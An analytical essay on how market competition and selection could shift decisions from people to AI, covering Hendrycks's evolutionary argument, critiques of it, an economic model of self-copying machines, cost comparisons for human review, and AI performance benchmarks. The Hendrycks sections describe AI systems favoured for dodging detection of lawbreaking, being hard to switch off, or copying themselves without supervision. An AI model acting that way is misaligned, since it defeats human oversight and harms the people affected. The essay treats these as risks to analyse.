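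Farmer and Belin's military example comes from Stanisław Lem's novel *Fiasco*. Two sides on a distant planet learn to jam each other's satellites, so each gives its own satellites more and more autonomy and, because material is difficult to lift into space, makes them self-reproducing. Eventually neither side controls them. Farmer and Belin found the story "all too believable" and warned that an agreement to dismantle self-reproducing weapons might come too late to be carried out.

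They also expected machines to evolve much faster than animals, because engineers can put everything learned from one model into the next. Farmer and Belin called this Lamarckian evolution, after the naturalist who wrongly believed that animals inherit acquired traits, such as a giraffe's stretched neck. They estimated that computers would have roughly the raw power of a human brain by about 2025. Because they assumed that computing power would grow a thousandfold every twenty years, a thousandfold error would move the date by only twenty years. They thought progress in software was much harder to predict.

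Farmer and Belin were willing to welcome the outcome if people shaped it well. They wrote that artificial life could be a disaster but could also be "the most beautiful creation of humanity". No species lasts forever, and they thought rejecting a successor without deeper consideration showed "a shallow anthropocentrism".

Other writers of the period reacted differently. Hans Moravec, a roboticist whose work Farmer and Belin used to estimate computing power, welcomed intelligent robots as humanity's descendants in *Mind Children* (1988). George Dyson, a historian of technology who took Butler's title for his own 1997 book, was closer to acceptance. He sided with nature but suspected that nature sided with the machines. Gregory Rawlins, a computer scientist, was more uneasy, as the title of his *Moths to the Flame* (1996) suggests.

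By 2000 some leading researchers treated this as an open question. In *Open Problems in Artificial Life*, Bedau, McCaskill and seven colleagues listed fourteen challenges. One was to evaluate how machines would influence the next major evolutionary transition of life. Another was to establish ethical principles, including on issues such as growing dependence on artificial life systems. The researchers saw "a vast potential for both good and harm" and called for public debate, but they neither predicted nor welcomed a takeover. They also warned that their questions about mind, machines and culture were more speculative than the others.

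### What selection requires

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must leave more successors than others. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems will meet all three.

Machines chosen by buyers seem to meet the conditions for natural selection. Companies sell different products, and customers adapt them further. Developers reuse code, data and designs, which makes new products resemble old ones. Buyers choose some products more often than others. Companies can also copy from one another. Hendrycks gives the example of Microsoft, which replaced its Internet Explorer browser with Edge, which is built on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

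But these conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks's own list of things that evolve includes car designs, musical genres and legal systems. To say that lending software evolves is therefore to say very little about what it will become. That depends on which traits help it sell, and on what developers change from one version to the next. The Price equation, a general description of how traits change over time, separates these two effects:

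Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*.

Here *z* is a trait, *w* is the number of successors an individual leaves, and Δ*z* is the average difference between an individual and its successors. A bar marks an average over the population, Cov is the covariance, and E is the average. The first term measures selection, and the second measures changes made in copying.

In a hypothetical market, banks use 100 copies of a program that approves 50% of its loans without a person and 100 copies of one that approves 90% without a person, so the average is 70%. The next year they buy 80 copies of the first program and 120 of the second. If the programs stay the same, the average rises to 74%, entirely because of selection. If a regulator makes developers lower the share by five percentage points in every new copy, the average falls to 69%. Banks still prefer the program that needs fewer people,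 but the redesign lowers the average by more than their preference raises it.

Selection pushes towards less human involvement only if buyers gain from it, so the argument still depends on the cost threshold. If machine decisions are cheaper and a reviewer is not worth paying for, evolutionary theory explains how buyers' separate purchases can together change a whole population of machines in a direction that no buyer planned, but it cannot show that either condition is true.

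### Breeding and natural selection

Hendrycks goes further and argues that selection will tend to make AI systems selfish. In his scenario, companies check an AI system's work carefully at first. After months or years without having to correct it, they stop checking to be more efficient. They then give it broader goals, such as running a marketing campaign, along with access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to hand over this much control lose out to competitors that do.

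The same competition rewards systems with weaker constraints. An AI system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will sometimes do better. A system that a company has built into its daily operations is also more likely to last than one it can easily switch off.

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system's information spread at the expense of others, even if the system has no selfish intentions. He often applies the word to a machine that automates a task and leaves someone jobless. By that definition, perfectly obedient lending software could be selfish. The definition makes his conclusion easier to establish, but also less alarming than it sounds.

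In their reply, *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but object that Hendrycks moves from this broad sense of natural selection to a narrower one. Animals usually become selfish through blind selection, in which nobody chooses which of them reproduce. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and differ in how many offspring they leave, but breeders have made many breeds meek and obedient by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding.

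Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are more like dogs than wild animals, because people decide which ones to develop and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing in the wild. But they agree with Hendrycks that it could be very dangerous if AI systems did "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money.

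Hendrycks had anticipated the comparison with breeding. He argues that competition often prevents people from choosing AI systems with the traits they would like. If one developer breeds out a dangerous but profitable trait, another can sell a system that still has it. Once a business or society depends on a system, it may be too late to select against it.

Boudry and Friederich respond with examples of competitive industries that became safer. Airlines compete intensely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety and partly because of regulation. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has far more uses than a reactor and that engineers understand it less well, so regulators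 will find it harder to list everything that could go wrong. They add that people bred plants and animals for centuries without understanding genes, though some of the crops turned out to be poisonous.

These examples are most reassuring where buyers bear the harm themselves. Airline passengers have reason to avoid a dangerous airline. With lending software, much of the harm falls on applicants, who had no say in the purchase. Liability and regulation could make the bank take that harm into account, but market competition alone would not. Boudry and Friederich similarly note that breeders have produced some fighting dogs that are dangerous to people, and that a "domesticated" AI weapon could be deadly too.

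The comparison with dogs is a good answer to the claim that markets will breed power-hungry machines by default, but a weaker one to the economic argument, which does not need such machines. A bank would gladly use honest, obedient lending software that needed no loan officers. Butler's original version already allowed for this. His machines spread because they are useful to people, which makes them domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense and is also why people come to depend on them.

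It may also become less clear who is doing the breeding. Pistillo and colleagues describe how AI developers have begun to delegate parts of their own research to AI agents. If agents designed and tested the next system and a person only approved its release, people would formally control its reproduction but might have little effective control. Boudry and Friederich point out that selection by intelligent machines would not be blind either. That is a reason to doubt that it would produce animal-like selfishness, but it would not restore human control.

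### An economy of self-copying machines

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes built a formal model of what happens when machines reproduce themselves in a competitive market. The model starts with firms that use hardware and electricity to make output, which they can turn into consumer goods or new hardware. The supply of electricity is fixed. Each firm runs one unit of hardware, which it must replace every period, and produces *f*(*e*) units of output from *e* units of electricity. When people make all the decisions, competition leads to the efficient result, in which each firm makes one replacement and sells the remaining *f*(*e*) − 1 units as consumer goods.

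Ely and Szentes then hand one decision to the machines. People still choose how much electricity a machine gets, and can unplug it, but its software determines how its output is divided. A machine of type *h* uses its first *h* units of output to make copies of itself, with the same software, and turns the rest into consumer goods. The efficient machine has *h* = 1, because it replaces itself exactly once. They ask what happens if an error creates a few machines with a slightly higher *h*, which make more copies and fewer goods.

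Whether the faulty machines spread depends on what buyers know. If buyers can read the software perfectly, the market price of any machine with *h* above 1 can be zero. A firm that owns one then earns nothing from its copies, so it gives the machine less electricity and the faulty type does not spread. Transparency does not guarantee this outcome, because the faulty machines would still spread if every type sold at the same price.

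If buyers cannot tell the machines apart at all, every machine has the same price and gets the same electricity. A machine with *h* = 1.1 leaves 1.1 copies per generation, compared with 1 for a normal machine, provided it has enough electricity to make them. After fifty generations, its descendants would number about 117 if nothing else in the economy changed. Types with a still higher *h* can displace them. In the only stable equilibrium, machines make nothing except machines and people have nothing to consume. No firm can profit by doing something different, since every machine on the market makes only copies of itself.

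Ely and Szentes's main result concerns the case in between, where buyers have imperfect information. Before buying a machine, they see a signal equal to the number of copies its producer made plus a random error *X*, which lies between −*a* and *a*. A normal producer makes one copy, so its signal can never exceed 1 + *a*. Suppose buyers destroy every machine with a higher signal, which is the worst case for the faulty type. Its growth factor per generation is then at least

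*h* · *G*(1 + *a* − *h*),

where *G*(*x*) is the probability that the error is no greater than *x*. This takes *h* to be small enough for the machine to have the electricity to make all its copies. At *h* = 1 the expression equals 1, so the population stays the same size. Its slope there is 1 − *g*(*a*), where *g* is the probability density of the errors. Ely and Szentes assume that this density is continuous, which means that it falls to zero at the edge of the range. The slope is therefore 1, and a machine with *h* slightly above 1 multiplies. It gains more from the extra copies than it loses through detection, however accurate the signal is, as long as it is not perfect. The efficient equilibrium is unstable, and the economy again has only one stable equilibrium, with no consumption.

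The strength of this result depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose *a* = 0.1, a faulty machine makes 1% more copies than normal, and buyers destroy the faulty machines they detect. If the density of the errors falls linearly from the middle of the range to zero at each end, buyers detect the machine only 0.5% of the time, and its type grows by about 0.5% per generation. If all errors in the range are equally likely, which breaks the assumption of continuity, buyers detect it 5% of the time, and its type shrinks by about 4% per generation. Buyers in the model also see only one signal for each machine. If they could combine signals from many related machines, they could notice a 1% difference that they would miss with a single signal.

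But the whole model depends on the assumption that machines install their own software on the machines they build, and that people cannot change it. In Boudry and Friederich's terms, such machines have gone feral. If firms instead installed a trusted master copy on each new machine, a faulty machine would still make too much hardware, but the new machines would work properly, and the fault would disappear with the machine in which it arose. Banks that buy lending software are normally in this position, since each new version comes from the supplier and does not inherit errors from the copy a bank was running.

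Ely and Szentes intend self-copying as a simplified picture of any process in which AI promotes the spread of AI, including training AI systems with other AI. Their result would apply more directly if systems trained their own successors and passed on tendencies that developers could not remove or reliably detect.

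## When a machine becomes the cheaper decision-maker

Machines spread through a market only if they save their buyers money. The argument therefore depends on machine decisions becoming cheaper than human ones, counting both the price of labour or computing and the owner's losses from errors.

In a hypothetical example, a bank officer who earns $60 an hour spends 30 minutes on each small-loan application and gets 5% of them wrong. Software costs 50 cents per application and gets 6% wrong. Each error costs the bank $1,000.

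| | Labour or computing | Expected loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | $30.00 | 5% × $1,000 = $50.00 | $80.00 |
| Software | $0.50 | 6% × $1,000 = $60.00 | $60.50 |

The bank saves $19.50 per application by switching to the worse judge. The software could get almost 8% of applications wrong before the officer became the cheaper choice. (The example leaves out the cost of anyone who supervises the software.)

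If an average error cost more than $2,950, the officer would be cheaper, because the software's one additional error per hundred applications would cost the bank more than it saves on wages. A bank would therefore tend to hand over small loans before large ones. Once the software's error rate falls to the officer's, the officer costs $29.50 more per application, however large the loss from an error.

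Fifty cents is a realistic price even for a leading AI model. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic had cut its prices by 20%, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Tokens are the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. At those prices, reading a loan file of 20,000 tokens and writing 5,000 tokens of analysis would cost 36 cents, about the cost of 22 seconds of the officer's time.

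### Simon's division of labour

Economists expected this comparison long before computers were capable enough for it to matter. The RAND Corporation paper *What have computers to do with management?* (1959) argued that as programmers solved the technical problems, the choice between a person and a computer would depend less on feasibility and more on economics.

Herbert Simon, an American economist and a founder of artificial intelligence research, took up the question a year later in his essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" He predicted that in much less than twenty-five years machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation, but he expected organisations to go on employing people. Langlois (2002) explains in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* that Simon's reason was comparative advantage. An organisation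 gets the most done by giving people and machines the tasks each is relatively better at, even if the machines are better at everything.

Simon supposed that computers were a hundred times faster than executives at making investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, with no difference in quality. Computers would then make the investment decisions, and executives would handle the grievances. By the same reasoning, a company would employ relatively fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers if computers were a thousand times faster at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster at taking dictation.

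Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage* describes comparative advantage as "the standard rebuttal for those who fear that machines will replace people". But that rebuttal is about jobs. In Simon's own example, the executives stay employed but no longer decide where the company's money goes, so he concedes that machines take over an important kind of decision.

Simon thought people still had their greatest advantage in flexible, general-purpose problem-solving, in using their senses and hands, and in being able to walk to wherever those abilities were needed. He seems to have expected that, as automation advanced, people would move from routine maintenance and the remaining assembly work into design, management and personal service. He also thought that "perhaps more of us will be salesmen".

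Langlois defended this forecast forty years later with an economic argument for why machines would stay narrow. A flexible machine is expensive to build, and it is almost always cheaper to simplify the surroundings until an inflexible one will do. Railway companies laid tracks across America because locomotives could not run on rough ground. The computer maker Dell let customers choose from a fixed menu of parts, so its automated system only had to handle variations its designers had listed in advance.

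People would handle whatever was not on the list. Langlois, following the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, described them as buffers between an unpredictable world and machinery that needs predictable input. For example, a professor turns an essay into a grade that the registrar can process, and a doctor turns a patient's symptoms into a diagnosis that nurses and pharmacists can act on.

Langlois expected that building "idiots-savants", machines that each do a narrow set of things well, would continue to make economic sense. The language models of the 2020s weaken that part of his case. A developer can train one model at great expense and sell it for accounting, translation, programming and much else, so flexibility now spreads a fixed cost over more customers. His point about simplifying a machine's surroundings still holds, but simplifying them does not always help people. A bank that standardises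 its loans and application forms has less need for an officer who can deal with unusual cases.

### Scarce machines and the wage ceiling

Comparative advantage keeps people in useful work as long as machines are scarce. Suppose, adapting Simon's figures, that an executive can make 1 investment decision or settle 1 grievance in an hour, while a machine can make 100 investment decisions or settle 10 grievances. A company has 10 executives and 1 machine, and must settle 10 grievances an hour. If the machine settles them, the executives can make 10 investment decisions in that hour. If the executives settle them, the machine can make 100, so the company gains 90 investment decisions an hour by leaving the grievances to people.

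Now suppose that each investment decision is worth $2. An hour of machine time is then worth $200, and settling a grievance by machine costs the company $20 in investment decisions that the machine could have made. A person who settles one grievance an hour can earn up to $20 an hour.

If manufacturers keep building machines, companies will eventually have enough of them for their most valuable uses, and the price of machine time will fall towards the cost of providing it. At $5 an hour, a machine settles a grievance for 50 cents, so a person who settles one an hour can earn no more than 50 cents an hour. People still have the same comparative advantage in settling grievances, because they could earn at most five cents an hour making investment decisions, but 50 cents an hour is not enough to live on.

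The general rule is short. Let *R* be the price of an hour of machine time, and *k* the number of hours a person needs to produce what the machine produces in one. The hourly wage *W* for that work cannot then exceed the machine's cost of producing the same output:

*W* ≤ *R*/*k*.

In the example, *k* is 10 for grievances and 100 for investment decisions. Comparative advantage directs people to the task with the smallest *k*, but it doesn't stop *R* from falling, so it puts no lower limit on the wage. The formula expresses Wiener's comparison with slave labour, with *R* replacing the slave's upkeep.

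The highest wage at which the loan officer can compete with the software depends on their error rates. The officer could match the software's cost of $60.50 by accepting $21 an hour instead of $60, because half an hour's pay would then be $10.50, on top of $50 in expected losses. If the software's error rate fell to 5%, the officer would have to accept $1 an hour. At 4%, the bank would prefer the software even if the officer worked for nothing.

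The ceiling does not limit wages where machines cannot do the work, where the law requires a person, or where customers are willing to pay for one. Cheap machines would also lower the prices of the things they make, so a low wage might buy more of those, though not necessarily more of anything that stayed scarce, such as land.

### Dividing a job into tasks

*The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, extends Simon's comparison of two tasks to a whole economy. In its model, production consists of tasks numbered from *N* − 1 to *N*, and people are relatively better at the higher-numbered ones. A bank could order its decisions this way, from approving small standard loans up to rescuing a failing corporate borrower.

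Machines are technically able to do the tasks up to some number *I*. For each of those tasks, an employer compares costs. If a machine produces one unit an hour and a worker produces *γ*(*i*) units of task *i*, the employer uses the machine when

*R* < *W*/*γ*(*i*).

This is the same wage ceiling as before, since *γ*(*i*) equals 1/*k*. A machine that can make a decision may therefore go unused for years if wages are low or machine time is expensive.

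When engineers raise *I*, machines displace people from some tasks. But production also becomes cheaper, and the added wealth increases demand for the tasks that people still do. Acemoglu and Restrepo later used the term "so-so technologies" for machines that are barely cheaper than the workers they replace. Software that saved the bank only $1 per application would displace the officer as completely as software that saved $50, but would create much less wealth to employ officers elsewhere.

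People also gain when the economy creates new tasks that suit them, which raises *N*. This has happened often enough to discredit forecasts of permanent unemployment. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why AI may be different. The electronic calculator replaced people who did arithmetic for a living, but it could not do their next jobs. An AI system with general cognitive skills might do new jobs as they arise, in which case new tasks would not help people for long.

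### Prediction and judgment

In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb divide a single decision into prediction, which estimates what will happen, and judgment, which determines how much each possible outcome matters. They argue that recent AI lowers the cost of prediction.

In lending, the prediction is the probability *d* that a borrower will default. Judgment supplies the gain *G* from a loan that the borrower repays and the loss *D* from one that fails. The bank should lend when (1 − *d*)*G* is greater than *dD*, or in other words when

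*d* < *G*/(*G* + *D*).

If a good loan brings in $200 and a bad one loses $3,800, the bank should lend to anyone whose chance of default is below 5%. Better software can estimate that chance more accurately, but the bank still has to decide whether to count the hardship of a family that loses its house as part of the loss from a default.

Agrawal and colleagues find that better prediction makes some kinds of human judgment more valuable and others less. They also show that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would improve those decisions. In 2017 slides with the same title, Gans considered the possibility that a person's judgment gets worse as the number of situations they have to watch increases. If so, machines could gain authority simply because people have too much to keep track of.

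The division also affects how many decisions people keep. A lender can choose *G* and *D* once for a whole class of loans and let software apply them to a million applications. A few people at head office would still exercise judgment, but every loan officer could lose the power to decide.

### When an organisation gives the AI authority

In the loan example, the officer's error rate is fixed, but people may take less care when a machine is likely to decide anyway. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) model this in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* by adapting Aghion and Tirole's theory of authority in firms.

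An employer must choose a project without knowing what each one is worth. A worker who makes an effort finds out with probability *e*. An AI finds the employer's best project with probability *E* and needs no effort. That project is worth *B* to the employer, but the worker prefers a different one, which is worth a fraction *α* of *B* to the employer. The worker gets a benefit *b* from the project they prefer and a fraction *β* of *b* from the employer's best project.

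If the worker has the authority to decide, the employer can expect

*eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB*,

because the worker follows the AI only after failing to find anything. If the AI decides, the employer can expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*,

because the worker's knowledge matters only when the AI fails.

The worker increases effort until the cost of a little more equals the benefit. That marginal benefit is (1 − *Eβ*)*b* for a worker with authority and (1 − *E*)*b* for a worker without it. Since *β* is at most 1, taking away authority never makes the worker try harder and usually makes the worker try less. Athey and colleagues compare this risk to that of a driver who will "fall asleep at the wheel".

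This example uses invented numbers to show how this can affect the employer. *α* is 0.9, *β* is 0.5, *b* is 1, and effort *e* costs the worker *e*²/2. The table gives the employer's expected value as a percentage of the best possible value, *B*.

| How often the AI finds the best project | Worker decides | AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| 50% of the time | 80.0 | 72.5 |
| 80% of the time | 86.0 | 83.6 |
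| 95% of the time | 92.4 | 95.2 |

An AI that is right 80% of the time leaves this employer worse off than no AI, because it makes the worker too complacent. The employer does best without AI until the AI is right about 89% of the time, and then does best to let it decide. Having the worker decide with the AI's help is never the best option, so a company like this would go from no automation to a complete handover in one step.

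That outcome depends heavily on the numbers, especially the assumption that a worker without an AI always finds a good project. Athey and colleagues also describe cases in which the worker should keep authority and a better AI is more useful, mainly because the worker's effort hardly responds to the AI's quality. In other cases, the employer gains by using an AI that is less reliable than it could be, or one whose recommendations the worker dislikes, because this keeps the worker alert.

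In the model, organisations therefore have a reason to delay a handover even when machine decisions are cheap, but that reason eventually disappears if the technology keeps improving. Once *E* is at least as large as *α*, the AI should decide no matter how hard the worker would have tried. Employers reach that point sooner when their interests differ greatly from those of their staff.

### Tests of the human refuge

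Simon expected people to keep their advantage in flexible problem-solving, and by late 2026 researchers had tested machines on several kinds of it.

The Remote Labor Index measures whether AI agents can complete real freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 projects in fields such as architecture, product design, game development and data analysis, mostly by buying past work from freelancers. Each project includes a written brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators judged the AI's work on each project, and it passed if most of them thought a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the professional's.

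In October 2025, the best agent produced passing work on 2.5% of projects. Evaluators found 46% of the AI submissions poor in quality and 36% incomplete, including 8-second videos where the brief required 8 minutes. Just over a year later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% for two other leading models.

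Mazeika and colleagues also defined a measure of cost, which they call autoflation:

1 − Σ min(*H*, *A*)/Σ *H*.

Here *H* is the price of the professional's work on a project and *A* is the cost of the cheapest AI version that passes, which counts as infinite if none does. The measure is the percentage by which AI lowers the total cost of the projects. The best agent of 2025 completed work worth $1,720 out of $143,991, so it would have lowered the total cost by only 1.2% even if it had been free. The projects it completed were evidently cheaper than average.

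A machine that fails on most projects can still be worth trying first. On a $200 project, a 41.3% chance of success saves $82.60 on average. Evaluators took 11.4 minutes to judge a submission, which would cost $11.40 at $60 an hour, so trying the machine first saves money on average if the computing costs less than about $71. Real clients might need longer, since the evaluators had the professional's version for comparison. The calculation also works only where someone can recognise a failure before it does harm, and a bank may not discover for years that it should have refused a loan.

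Freelance projects are mostly execution, because someone else has already decided what the work is for. Medical diagnosis is closer to a pure decision, and it is one of Langlois's examples of human buffering. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. The company's researchers had introduced the test used in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters, in which a doctor or an AI starts with a short summary and must ask a gatekeeper, a separate language model, for everything else. The researchers measure both diagnostic accuracy and the cost of visits and tests.

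MAI-DxO simulates a panel of physicians who suggest possible diagnoses and choose which questions to ask or tests to order next. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it reached the right diagnosis in 83% of difficult cases. Physicians were right in 36% when they could use textbooks and online references and in 22% when they could not. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the investigations cost less when the system planned them than when doctors did.

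Microsoft's system made far fewer errors than the physicians on the difficult cases (17% against 64%), whereas the machine in the loan example was cheaper despite making more. If hospitals saw the same difference, the system would be cheaper than the physician however large the loss per error. But the cases were simulations, and Microsoft compared the system with individual physicians, whereas a hospital would normally send such patients to specialists. The study did not measure whether anyone's health would improve. Microsoft plans to test the system on patients at a Boston hospital.

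A separate study evaluated an older OpenAI model on the cases of real emergency patients. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reported that the model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. This gap is smaller than the one in Microsoft's simulations. The researchers emphasised that their results did not mean hospitals could remove physicians from diagnosis, according to Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026).

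Forecasting world events is a good test of whether machines can handle situations nobody has listed in advance. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares professional forecasters with bots.

The economic argument does not require the bots to outperform people. If their errors were equally costly, the owner of the decision would choose whichever was cheaper to run, and a team of professionals would almost certainly cost more than the computing. But forecasting is entirely prediction in Agrawal and colleagues' sense, so even if the bots were clearly better at it, that would have little bearing on who should decide what to do about a forecast.

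The freelance and medical results go against Simon's view of where people would keep their advantage, at least for problems that someone can give a machine as text or files. They support the premise that machine decisions become cheaper for a growing range of work. They are much weaker evidence about decisions that set an organisation's direction, because in each test people had chosen the problem and what would count as a good answer.

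### Where people are still cheaper

Even the best model in Anthropic's comparison failed on more than half of the freelance projects. Mazeika and colleagues examined failures in 2025 and found that many agents could not check and correct their own work, especially when this meant looking at a building from several angles or playing a game. The index also leaves out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team, so a perfect score would not show that machines could do all remote work.

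People also have information that nobody has recorded. Athey and colleagues describe a hiring manager who notices qualities missing from an applicant's CV and a truck driver who comes across unusual roadworks. In the Microsoft study, the gatekeeper supplied the results of any physical examination the system requested. In a hospital, someone has to examine the patient, and may notice something the system did not ask about. Simon was right that eyes, hands and legs would be hard to replace, but a person employed only to gather information for a machine no longer makes the decision.

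People can also be cheaper than machines when the volume of work is small, as Wiener saw with small businesses. That advantage is smaller now that an owner can often describe a new task to a general model in ordinary language.

Computing can be expensive when a task is long. At Anthropic's price of $40 per million output tokens, a model that wrote five million tokens on a project would cost $200, as much as the median freelancer in the Remote Labor Index. In the model's fast mode, which costs twice as much, 2.5 million tokens would cost $200.

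## Whether it pays to keep a human reviewer

In the loan example, software deciding alone costs the bank $60.50 per application. Suppose the bank adds a reviewer, paid $60 an hour, who spends ten minutes on each application and lowers the error rate from 6% to 5.5%. The review costs $10 and saves $5 in losses from errors. This raises the bank's total to $65.50 per application, so a bank that counts only its own costs will drop the reviewer.

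The comparison comes out differently if it includes other people. Suppose each error also costs someone outside the bank $1,500.

| | Cost to the bank | External loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | $80.00 | 5% × $1,500 = $75.00 | $155.00 |
| Software alone | $60.50 | 6% × $1,500 = $90.00 | $150.50 |
| Software and reviewer | $65.50 | 5.5% × $1,500 = $82.50 | $148.00 |

Software with a reviewer is now the cheapest arrangement overall. The bank still prefers software alone, which saves it $5 per application but costs everyone else $7.50.

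### When review survives

Let *s* be the cost of reviewing a decision, *r* the reduction in the error rate, *L* the owner's loss from an error and *X* the external loss. The owner keeps the reviewer if

*rL* > *s*,

whereas everyone taken together is better off with the reviewer if

*r*(*L* + *X*) > *s*.

Owners drop worthwhile reviews when *s* lies between *rL* and *r*(*L* + *X*). In the example, *r* is 0.005 and *s* is $10, so an error has to cost more than $2,000 to justify the review. An error costs the bank $1,000, and the bank and the outsider together $2,500. If a court made the bank pay more than $1,000 of the outsider's loss, the bank would save money by keeping the reviewer.

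The bank could also review only some applications. Suppose the software marks the 10% of applications where its prediction is least certain, and these contain half the errors that a reviewer would correct. Reviewing only those costs $1 and saves $2.50, averaged over all applications, so even a selfish bank would do it. The premise that removing the reviewer lowers costs is therefore too strong if it covers all review, though it is more plausible for routine review. But a bank that reviews only the marked applications will miss the errors the software makes with high confidence.

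The value of *r* depends on two things, because a reviewer corrects some of the software's errors and spoils some of its correct decisions. If *p* is the software's error rate, *a* the share of errors the reviewer corrects and *b* the share of correct decisions the reviewer spoils, then

*r* = *ap* − *b*(1 − *p*).

A reviewer who corrects a third of the errors and spoils 1.6% of the correct decisions lowers the error rate from 6% to about 5.5%. If the supplier improves the software until it gets only 4% wrong, the same reviewer, working just as carefully, raises the error rate to about 4.2%. Both the applicants and the bank would then be better off without the review, even if it were free, unless the errors it corrected were unusually harmful.

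### People who overrule machines

Evidence from before the current language models suggests that people often spoil good decisions. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online questionnaire gave each applicant a score of green, yellow or red. Managers saw the scores but could hire whomever they preferred. People hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25% longer, which mattered to the firms because the median worker left after 99 days and spent the first several weeks in paid training.

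Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant while one with a better score went unhired. In the average pool of applicants, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Among 445 managers, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with hires who stayed in the job for 6% to 7% less time. If managers had mostly been acting on information that the test missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers. Managers also sometimes passed over green and yellow applicants for a lower-scoring red one, then hired them in a later month. The greens hired later stayed about 14% longer than the red applicant hired before them, and the yellows about 12% longer.

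The study was observational, and its data did not include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would look like one who had ignored them. The work was also simple and solitary, and managers may know more about applicants for complicated jobs than a test shows. But for the workers whose hourly output the firms recorded, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that managers were trading longer stays for higher productivity.

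In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, sometimes with the patient's clinical history, and sometimes with both or neither. They judged the readings against the combined opinion of five specialists. The AI, a 2019 model, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its estimates, they moved towards them, but on average they became no more accurate and took about 4% longer.

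Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Radiologists did better when the AI predicted with high confidence that a disease was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight relative to their own opinion, and they treated it as independent evidence although both came largely from the same image. A radiologist who notices a faint shadow and then sees that the AI's estimate leaves disease possible may be counting the same shadow twice.

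The radiologists did have something to add. The clinical history, which the AI could not use, made them more accurate, and an ideal combination of their knowledge with the AI's would have been better than the AI alone. (A current language model can read a clinical history too, so that advantage has probably shrunk.)

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated whether the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist who sees the AI's estimate should decide each case for one common X-ray finding, assuming that a radiologist costs $10 per patient and the AI nothing. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As the cost of a miss rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to 51%, but mostly without seeing the AI's estimate.

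The $100 is what a miss costs society. A hospital that bore only a tenth of the harm from its errors would hand almost every case to the machine until a miss cost society about $1,000.

### Teams of people and machines

Experiments on many other tasks have found similar results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by a Hedges' *g* of 0.64, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. Hedges' *g* is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results.

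The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people beat the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI beat people, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One set of experiments in the review shows both patterns with the same design. People were right 81% of the time when identifying birds in photographs, compared with 73% for the AI and 90% for the two together. They were right 55% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 73% for the AI and 69% for the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the machine. In more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, the person made the final decision.

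Most of those systems predate generative AI, so the same researchers repeated the analysis for newer ones. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies, and the researchers checked samples of the agents' work. Their October 2026 update covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with generative AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever was better, the person or the AI, by 0.35. That shortfall is larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap.

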